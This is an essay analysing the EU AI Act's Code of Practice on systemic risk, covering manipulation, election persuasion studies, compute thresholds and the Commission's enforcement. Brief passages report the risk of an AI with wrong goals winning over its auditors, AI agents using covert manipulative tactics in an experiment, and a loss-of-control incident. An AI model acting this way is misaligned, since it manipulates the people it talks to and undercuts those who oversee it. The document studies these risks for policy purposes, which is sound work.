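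Critics of the narrower list had a better argument in Article 51. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter whose signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, points out that a model can enter the top tier because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models. If every systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, the provider of a hugely popular but less advanced model might have nothing to assess, and classifying the model would be pointless, which lawmakers can hardly have wanted. The argument is much weaker for models that qualify through their capabilities, since their providers would have plenty to assess either way.

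The negotiators also had good grounds to object to the treatment of rights as a category. Article 3(65) does not rank fundamental rights below public health or security. Whether discrimination is specific to advanced models is an empirical question. CDT Europe's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research on dialect prejudice which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against African American English, even though they understand it better. A harm that grows with scale in this way could plausibly count as a systemic risk under the Act, and the drafters' summary of their changes did not explain why it fell short.

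The negotiators also questioned whether the drafters could make this decision, citing EU case law that reserves the essential rules of a law to the legislature. But the Code cannot change the Act. Its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over the Code's, and the third draft's preamble warned that a gap in the Code did not free providers from their duty to assess systemic risks. This weakens the charge that the drafters had rewritten the law, but it supports the negotiators' complaint about legal uncertainty, because a signatory could follow the Code in full and still miss a risk that the Act covers.

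The first example is the best evidence for people who fear overreach. A company's politics is not a capability of its model, so it does not meet the definition, however large its effects. Many people support the law's strictest duties for models because of pathogens and cyberattacks, but an official who had to decide which positions were extreme would be using that law to supervise opinions. The negotiators could reply that they cared about the consequences, which they thought could "deeply disrupt Europe's economy and democracy". A company whose chatbot millions of people consult might well sway an election without any capability that its rivals lack. That danger deserves a rule of some kind, but it comes from the company's reach and ownership, while the definition starts from capabilities.

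### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters' second reason for shortening the list was that other laws already covered the risks they removed. CDT Europe went through those laws one by one and found each of them patchy:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to AI systems. A product built on a top-tier model may fall into no regulated category, and even for high-risk systems the provider must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by supplying technical information. A bias inside someone else's model may be beyond its control.
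- Regulators were still working out how the General Data Protection Regulation applies to AI models, and the European Data Protection Board wanted them to decide case by case whether a model counts as anonymous and so falls outside the law.
- The DSA's duty to assess risks applied only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it reached a model developer only if the company also ran such a service.
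- The Digital Markets Act includes no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights at all.

There is also a practical case for dealing with a flaw at its source. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, compared models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of certifying every vehicle that uses them. The comparison works well for a bias that every recruitment tool built on the same model inherits, but less well for harms that depend on how a customer uses the model, as Hugging Face had argued about discrimination.

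CDT Europe's worry about biased hiring looks justified, because the Act's high-risk rules have since been delayed. The drafters have the stronger case on sexual abuse images, though not a complete one. The DSA gave the Commission a way to investigate the Grok images, but lawmakers would not have needed their 2026 ban if existing law had been enough.

### Risks that can be measured

From the start, the drafters wanted companies to set thresholds in advance and act when a model reached them, which requires a way to measure the model against those thresholds. In the third draft, they made measurable levels optional for risks outside the list, citing feedback that such levels may not suit every risk. They also replaced the requested forecasts of harmful outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, with forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because stakeholders had said outcomes are harder to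 predict.

The same standard can count against the risks that stayed on the list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), written just after the third draft came out, accepted only cyber offence as a risk that companies could measure and mitigate. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current models, noted that developers would decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant, and described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. Hugging Face argued that a large company could always produce some results that sounded relevant, while small and open developers depended on scientific methods that did not yet exist. It suggested moving the other three risks to the optional list until the next review.

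The intrusion into Hugging Face's own platform sixteen months later makes it hard to call loss of control science fiction. But it does not show that a company could have measured the risk beforehand, so Hugging Face's point about method holds up better than its judgment of what was plausible.

Critics suspected that convenience had shaped the new list as much as science had. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, the chairs defended the list partly on the grounds that many companies already used similar safety frameworks. Its signatories replied that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child abuse material, and they feared that the chairs were under pressure to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign. The critic in Tech Policy Press reported that one anonymous participant wanted lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI.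 This is thin evidence of motive, but the incentive is obvious, because a voluntary code protects nobody if no large company signs it.

Under Measure 4.1 of the final text, signatories must define measurable tiers, based on model capabilities, for each of the four listed risks. For any other systemic risk, they may use different criteria if tiers do not suit it. The drafters thus stopped treating the lack of a good measure as a reason to ignore a risk, but kept the strictest duties for the four. Even those duties were still being worked out after the Code's adoption, when the Commission's taskforce of signatories was discussing how to forecast risks and what to do about harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

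### The final structure

The rules on systemic risk are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose Appendix 1 sorts the matter into four parts.

Appendix 1.1 names five types of risk, one for each of the interests that Article 3(65) protects. It then lists many examples that signatories "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and false content. Most of the examples come from the third draft's appendix, where they were listed for "potential consideration". The drafters added public mental health, economic security and the concentration of power. Someone worried about a company using a popular model to push its owner's politics could at least start from the concentration of power.

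Appendix 1.2 of the Code sets out three "essential" characteristics for deciding whether a risk is systemic. They come from the definition in Article 3(65) of the Act and concern high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread across the value chain. The appendix also lists six "contributing" characteristics, such as speed, irreversibility and whether a few people can cause disproportionate harm. These help a company think about a risk but are not part of the Act's definition.

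Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors, such as the number of users or access to tools. After the third draft, the drafters added one capability, the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". A company or official can use it to connect a rights risk to what a model can do, a connection the drafters had found missing in March. They also added the production of misinformation to the tendencies, alongside hallucination and discriminatory bias.

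Appendix 1.4 lists the same four specified systemic risks as in March. Harmful manipulation, which concerns the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, is the most closely related to elections.

### How other risks come back in

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must always identify the four specified risks. It must also compile its own list of risks that its model could pose, starting from the five types, then analyse their nature and sources and decide which are systemic. In compiling the list, it must consider research, information about similar models, near misses, and anything relevant that the AI Office has published or told it.

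A chatbot that gives voters false statements about a candidate involves false content and democratic processes, both of which are among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the company should put the problem on its list. It then looks at the sources of the risk, which here include a tendency to produce misinformation and a large number of users. When it applies the tests in Appendix 1.2, it may find that its newest model makes fewer false statements than older ones and conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. In that case, it can stop there. If it finds instead that the new model's errors are much more convincing and that voters act on them, it has to keep the risk. It must then build scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before release.

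The glossary loosens the wording further by defining "including" as introducing "a non-exhaustive set that is to be understood as the minimum required", and it extends this to variations such as "includes". Lists introduced this way are therefore open throughout the chapter, a point lawyers often dispute when a text gives examples. The CBRN entry, for example, "includes" significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, so a company has to examine at least that and may have to examine other ways in which its model could enable an attack. The entry on harmful manipulation mentions effects on fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics", so one of the four risks still covers part of the discrimination problem.

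The clause does not add a fifth specified risk, because Appendix 1.4 introduces the four without the word "including". What each of the four covers, however, can still expand. Where Appendix 1 is in doubt, the Code asks signatories to read it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm and the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). This limit protects against overreach, but it depends on a definition whose meaning is itself disputed.

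### Discrimination and mass-produced false information

Critics can still say that the list no longer includes two of the harms people most associate with AI. Large-scale discrimination was a named risk in two drafts and large-scale misinformation in one, but neither is a specified risk now. Both remain as examples in Appendix 1.1, but a company may drop them after its own analysis, and it then doesn't have to test for them or get an outside evaluation. If the company keeps them, it has to pay for the testing itself.

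Defenders of the final text can argue that no company may simply ignore these harms. Signatories must draw on the examples and keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessment. The AI Office can request that record, ask why a company set discrimination aside, and judge the reasons. Defenders can also cite CDT Europe's 2024 warning that a duty to look for disinformation may lead to censorship. The censorship argument is persuasive for misinformation, where a company's wrong decision can suppress lawful speech, but weak for a model that marks down job applicants because of their names.

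The chairs wanted a narrower reading than their text guarantees. In a statement published with the final chapter, they said they had drafted it assuming that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, since the core of the definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They urged the Commission to issue enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to such risks. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission instead named "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks. That phrase matches one of the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, so the Commission could add it without going beyond the Code.

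Outsiders will find it hard to tell which interpretation companies follow. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office, but they publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A company that considered discrimination and ruled it out may never have to disclose this publicly.

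## Harmful manipulation and the link to elections

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the Code's four specified systemic risks whose description mentions democratic processes. Every signatory must assess it, so it is the surest way for risks to elections to come under the Act's strictest duties for models.

The European Commission's text defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets can be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition includes "significantly enhancing" capabilities for all three means, particularly in long conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. The text mentions democratic processes only in its last sentence, as something these capabilities "could undermine". A risk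 can therefore meet the definition without any damage to an election.

### What the definition covers

The Code's glossary does not define "strategic" or "distortion". In ordinary use, a strategic act serves a plan, which could belong to a campaign, a foreign state, the company or the model itself. If a chatbot accidentally gets a candidate's record wrong, the answer serves no plan and reaches one voter, so it falls outside the definition. The case would be harder to decide if the chatbot gave millions of people the same wrong answer. The glossary's definition of deception covers behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs and does not require intent, but the distortion would still have to be strategic.

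A model's political slant is usually outside the definition too, since a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it. But if an owner tuned a popular chatbot to win users over to a party, the definition would cover it as a plan aimed at a large population. Two models with the same slant could therefore be treated differently depending on their owners' intent, which would be hard to prove without the companies' internal records.

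"Distortion" is the more difficult word because it could mean either that people end up believing something false or that something bypassed their judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the second meaning. It describes rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons that people are free to weigh, and manipulation as circumventing their capacity to reason. On that view, a chatbot that changed a million votes with honest evidence would not have caused any distortion.

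The Code's wording is less clear, because it lists persuasion beside deception as one of three alternative means, which could be read as making persuasion alone enough. The better reading is that persuasion is only the means and a provider or official must still point to a distortion, since the reference to distortion would otherwise be redundant. But true statements can distort too. David Rand, a senior author of two large studies of AI persuasion, told AIhub, in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

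The Code gives no number for a "large population". The other possible target, a high-stakes decision-maker, can be a single person, such as a minister or a safety tester at an AI company. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions the danger that an AI system with the wrong goals could win over the people who audit it. The decision-maker part of the definition does not concern elections, and it is the closest to a catastrophic-risk mandate.

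The phrase about influence that people cannot detect looks like a limit, but the word "particularly" makes it a point of emphasis. Open persuasion can qualify as well. It is also unclear what people would have to detect:

- They might need to know that they are talking to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.
- They might need to know that the machine is trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested this in two studies with 3,208 people, some of whom read a warning that developers or users can instruct chatbots to persuade. In one study, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take.
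- They might need to notice false claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied.

Covert influence is hard to study because asking people for consent reveals it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics AI agents used in a covert field experiment that the organisers discontinued.

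### From capability to political content

Before releasing a model, a company might consider that a foreign state could use it to run thousands of accounts that chat with undecided voters. Under the Code, the company writes this up as a scenario, gathers outside evidence such as research and records of past incidents, and tests the model, perhaps by having people talk to it and measuring how much their opinions change. It then estimates the risk and compares the model with the tiers it has set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and assess it again.

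Until the company reaches the safeguards, the duty is mainly about capability, since the tiers measure what the model can do. The test conversations need topics, but the company can use a balanced set of issues without anyone having to decide which opinions are correct.

The duty can turn into a restriction on political content, depending on the safeguards a company chooses. The Code's examples include filtering a model's outputs and training it to refuse certain requests. Refusals about pathogens can be narrow because dangerous instructions are a tiny part of what people ask for. A filter cannot remove persuasiveness in the same way, because it is a general skill. A model that finds relevant facts and answers objections is useful to teachers and doctors as well as to political campaigns. A company that cannot remove the skill may instead make its chatbot refuse to discuss topics such as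 candidates or immigration.

The company must also send the AI Office a report listing the topics on which it intends the model to refuse instructions. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which for this risk may well be political conversations. An official could ask why elections are missing from the list. The Code does not oblige a company to add them, and some of its wording weighs against doing so. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary, and signatories recognise the value of targeted methods that preserve a model's beneficial uses.

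Some safeguards don't require a company to take a view on politics, such as verifying customers who buy access in bulk, shutting down networks of fake accounts, or stopping its model from posing as a human. Detecting such networks still requires some monitoring of real use, and the Code's examples include watching social media and public forums. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office and the signatories met in July 2026 and discussed how information on real-world use could support risk assessments. A company that wants to know how often people use its model for political persuasion has to classify political conversations, using privacy-preserving methods if it follows the Code's suggestions.

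### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. Researchers compare their answers with those of a control group and report the effect in points on the scale, not as a share of votes. An average shift of nine points could mean that a few people changed sides or that everyone moved a little.

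In the largest of these experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and what it knew about the user.

Three large experiments followed in 2026. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots against short campaign videos. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people would sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the experiments with expert persuaders, AI competed with crowd workers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions.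 The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Experiment | People persuaded | AI compared with | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions, 2025 | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average; an estimated 15.9 for the most persuasive set-up |
| Chen and colleagues, campaign videos, 2026 | 19,145 | A 30–60 second video | On immigration, AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5 |
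| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions, 2026 | 14,779 | A neutral chat | 12.8 percentage points more people signed in one study and 19.7 in the other |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders, 2026 | 6,923 | Elite debaters | AI moved opinions 4.6 points further |

A chatbot that argued for a candidate could also sway voters. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported the candidate and had a larger effect on opponents. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

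Much of the effect on opinions seems to come from the amount of information the AI provides. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, although the Code names personalised targeting as one of its three means of manipulation. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

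Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to fabricate facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making more claims.

These results suggest limiting how much text a model can send and how fast, whether or not the content is political. This would make the model much less useful to ordinary users, who want long, quick answers. A company could limit only automated messaging accounts, but limiting only political conversations would again regulate a topic.

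### What would count as "significant"

The Code does not specify the baseline against which a model must "significantly" enhance persuasion. If the baseline is no persuasion, an effect of 9.4 points would probably count, as would the effects of many models far from the frontier. If the baseline is a skilled human, the best models still qualify, at least in text. AI beat the professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and none of 275 individual human persuaders clearly exceeded it.

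It is less clear how much more persuasive the most advanced models are than other AI models. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. They also used a second model to pick the most persuasive reply at each turn for Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model. This raised its effect from about six points to nine, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An influence campaign may therefore not need a frontier model, which is awkward for a law that limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. However, Chen and colleagues found that 2025 models outperformed campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study of Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference.

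The effects also fade. In a follow-up five to ten months after the debater and canvasser experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A conversation in the final week before an election probably matters much more than one months earlier.

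Opinion scores may not predict what people do. In the petition experiments, the conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructions to provide information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. A tier built on opinion surveys could therefore miss a model that is good at getting a party's supporters to vote.

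All of these experiments paid people to take part, and few voters would choose to argue with a chatbot for 14 minutes, the median in the debater study. Hackenburg and colleagues note in that study that the number of people a message reaches can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive it is. A widely used chatbot may therefore do more damage than a more persuasive one with few users.

Frontier models are already more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. A provider must define at least one tier that its model has not reached, so it needs one above expert level, but the experiments do not show where persuasion becomes dangerous. A threshold based on lasting changes in behaviour, compared with human campaigners and freely available models, would be easier to defend than one based on opinions measured five minutes after a chat. However, it would take months to measure,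 a long delay for a company waiting to release a model.

### How developers treat manipulation

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction from Google. Persuasion was one of the four risks it tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion and said it would address the risk through other means, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. This replaced a capability test with a rule about political use, which is the shift that critics of the Code fear. OpenAI then signed the Code, so it still has to define measurable tiers for manipulation for the EU.

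Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the new level "exploratory" and says it covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google's version is narrower than the Code's in some respects. It covers only direct conversations between people and AI and requires the possibility of severe harm, while the Code's entry also covers other channels and has no such threshold.

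Akbulut and colleagues describe the tests behind Google's approach. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, others talked to a model with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a control group read information cards. The researchers counted the manipulative tactics and measured how much people's beliefs and choices changed.

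How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so a tier based on tactics might miss the models that change the most minds. Basing the tier on changed minds instead would also count honest persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. Results also varied by country and subject, and the model was least effective on health. A test on investment decisions in the UK is therefore weak evidence about an election in Poland, and a company that takes the risk seriously will have to test on politics, probably in several countries.

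Akbulut and colleagues also cite model cards and similar documents in which Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI refer to manipulation or related ideas. A mention in a model card is a much weaker commitment than a threshold that triggers safeguards.

### Too vague or too broad

The European Partnership for Democracy, a Brussels-based network that supports democracy, welcomed the mention of democratic processes but found the wording "abstract". In *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), it called for a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", modelled on the DSA. It wanted the Code to name concrete threats, including cloned voices that discourage people from voting, fabricated news about candidates or voting procedures, and fake election records. If the Code doesn't name such threats, a company could test its model for general persuasion without considering whether it can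 imitate an election authority.

The Partnership also argued that the rest of the AI Act does not protect elections well enough. The Act's ban on manipulative AI practices applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely, and the Partnership thinks the link between the system and the harm would be very hard to prove. The high-risk rules cover systems "intended" to influence votes, so the maker of a general-purpose tool can say it had no such intention.

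People who fear overreach have the opposite complaint, that the same sentence is too broad. CDT Europe warned during the drafting that every political campaign tries to persuade. The experiments strengthen this objection, because current models change opinions largely by supplying information, much of it accurate. A charity that uses a chatbot to explain why people should sign a petition on animal welfare is acting lawfully, but its success would count towards the model's persuasive capability. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the debater study that cheap, skilled advocacy could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

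Some of the Partnership's proposals would add to this worry. The Partnership wants providers to restrict hyper-personalised features in electoral contexts and to favour "verified, non-partisan data sources" in civic uses. Someone would have to decide which contexts are electoral and which sources are non-partisan, and during a campaign both decisions would be political.

The two complaints are easier to reconcile for lies about how an election works than for arguments about whom to vote for. A false polling date, a forged results sheet and a cloned voice of an election official are deceptive whichever party benefits, and a company can test for them and block them without judging anyone's opinions. The Code could name these without covering more ordinary campaigning. But it would then leave out a campaign that talks honestly and at length to every undecided voter, the kind the experiments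 suggest would work.

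## The European Commission's powers to widen or narrow the rules

Since the experts finished the Code in July 2025, the European Commission has had the most influence over how far the rules on systemic risk reach. It can separately change which models the rules cover and, through how it interprets the text, which harms. If the Commission lowered the threshold for the top tier, more companies would have to test whether their models help people make bioweapons, but companies already in the tier would have nothing new to examine. If it announced that discrimination always counts as a systemic risk, the tier would stay the same size, but every provider in it would have more to examine.

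### Which models are in the top tier

*Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the amended provision, lists two ways a model can enter the top tier. The model can have high-impact capabilities, which officials judge with benchmarks and other technical tools, or the Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement.

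The first route depends mostly on a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a total, though Carey describes it as a rate per second. A cluster performing 10^18 operations per second would reach it in about four months, and one ten times faster would reach it in about 12 days. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros.

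Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the strict duties apply.

For the second route, the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Under the annex, a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Carey points out that lawmakers did not explain how to weigh the criteria or whether a model has to meet all of them. The Commission therefore has wide discretion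 and could designate a model mainly because it is popular. The Commission's research centre published an outside study on using popularity as a criterion, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues' *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025).

### A fixed threshold and a moving standard

The group of covered models can change even without amendments to the Act. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so each stronger release raises the standard and older models fall further below it. The threshold of 10^25 operations is fixed, and more models cross it every year.

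Suppose a company used 2 × 10^25 operations in 2024 to train one of the best models of its day. By late 2026 the model is far behind the frontier and arguably no longer has high-impact capabilities, but its training compute is still above the threshold, so the presumption applies. Article 52 has the provider present its counter-arguments with the original notification, when the model was near the frontier and the arguments were weakest. Partly for this reason, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission for a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption.

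Carey cites estimates that about 25 models had passed the threshold by 2025 and that the computation used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months. The Code's drafters, who had written the safety chapter for 5 to 15 providers, warned of estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do this through a delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under powers given to it by the legislature. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The technology lobby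 group CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that the Commission had left an "outdated compute threshold" in place when it proposed amending the Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026.

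The Commission can therefore widen the group of covered models by leaving the threshold unchanged. This should concern people who fear overreach, since companies with fairly ordinary models come under rules meant for the most advanced ones. It should also concern people worried about catastrophes, because each additional provider takes up some of the AI Office's time. But a higher threshold could miss dangerous models, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

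### ESM3, a biology model outside the rules

ESM3 is a model that designs proteins. A user supplies partial information about a protein, such as a stretch of its sequence or a keyword for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, made the smallest of three versions free to download and offered the other two only through an online service with safety filters. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) asked whether the AI Act requires anyone to examine what a malicious user could do with ESM3.

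The researchers divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They based these judgments on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Still, this kind of danger comes first on the Code's list.

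The strict duties apply to ESM3 only if it is a general-purpose AI model. Such a model must have "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", but the Act doesn't make clear whether many different tasks within protein science are enough. Recital 98 suggests they might be enough, because it treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a lot of data by self-supervision. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters.

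The Commission's 2025 guidelines, by contrast, suggest that ESM3 falls outside the rules. Under their indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. EvolutionaryScale reported that training the largest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, although Qureshi and colleagues give that figure for the smallest version. The largest version therefore meets the compute threshold, but no version produces human language. The guidelines also give models of weather and physical systems as examples that fall outside the rules.

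The loophole comes largely from the Commission's interpretation, and the Commission could close it without asking legislators. It could drop the language criterion, or accept that ESM3 is general within its field and then designate it under the second route. Qureshi and colleagues note that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an input and output type, which suggests that lawmakers had such models in mind. But the Commission would also have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That would be hard to justify for a model that excels at proteins but has almost no other use. Amending Article 51 so that a model need not be general-purpose would be a simpler solution, but it would take much longer.

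A broader reading of "general-purpose" would probably also cover other biology models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and so bring in some academic developers who have never dealt with the AI Office. It would not extend the rules to new harms, such as those to elections or from discrimination. A provider of a protein model would in principle have to consider every systemic risk, but most of them have little to do with a model that cannot converse. Someone who wants a law strictly about catastrophes could support covering ESM3 and still oppose adding harms to the list.

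### Requests, tests, orders and fines

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice. Officials had been holding these dialogues for a year before the Office could impose penalties.

If dialogue is not enough, the Commission can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. It can then require the company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

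The Commission needs more justification as it moves along this sequence. A request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, as Mondaq explains, but the Commission need not suspect anything. Before the Commission can order a company to mitigate a systemic risk, Article 93 of the Act requires that its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. The Commission could therefore ask a company about its chatbot's answers on candidates fairly easily, but to make the company change those answers it would need evidence from tests and a defensible reading of "systemic risk".

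The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) confirmed the same afternoon that companies had received the requests. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by the Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, which appeared on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

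Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions were mainly about how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies handle outside safety recommendations and monitor a model's use after release. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The other requests, to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data, which are unrelated to systemic risk.

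Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not replying. By 11 October officials were still reviewing the answers, and the requests had not established any breach, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 are harder to police for now because their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* explains.

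The known safety questions are therefore about theft, testing and monitoring, all of which matter for weapons and loss of control. Questions about monitoring could also concern political or discriminatory uses, but there is no reported sign that they did.

### "Threats to fundamental rights"

The evidence from August is a little less clear because the European Commission's announcement when enforcement began listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the Code's four specified systemic risks, as though this were a fifth.

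The Commission was probably only summarising loosely. The list follows the words "such as", and a news item cannot amend the Act or the Code. The mention of fundamental rights wasn't new either. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (The Star, July 2025) had already included them in the Commission's description of what these models could affect, and Article 3(65) names them. The wording may also have come from the Code's entry on harmful manipulation, which mentions damage to fundamental rights.

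However, the Commission put rights on the same level as the four risks that every signatory must assess, a year after the Code's drafters had deliberately left them off that list. The drafters had also urged the Commission to declare that the strict duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. A company's compliance team would notice both facts, and because signatories must take account of what the AI Office publishes, even a carelessly worded sentence could lead a cautious provider to do more work on rights.

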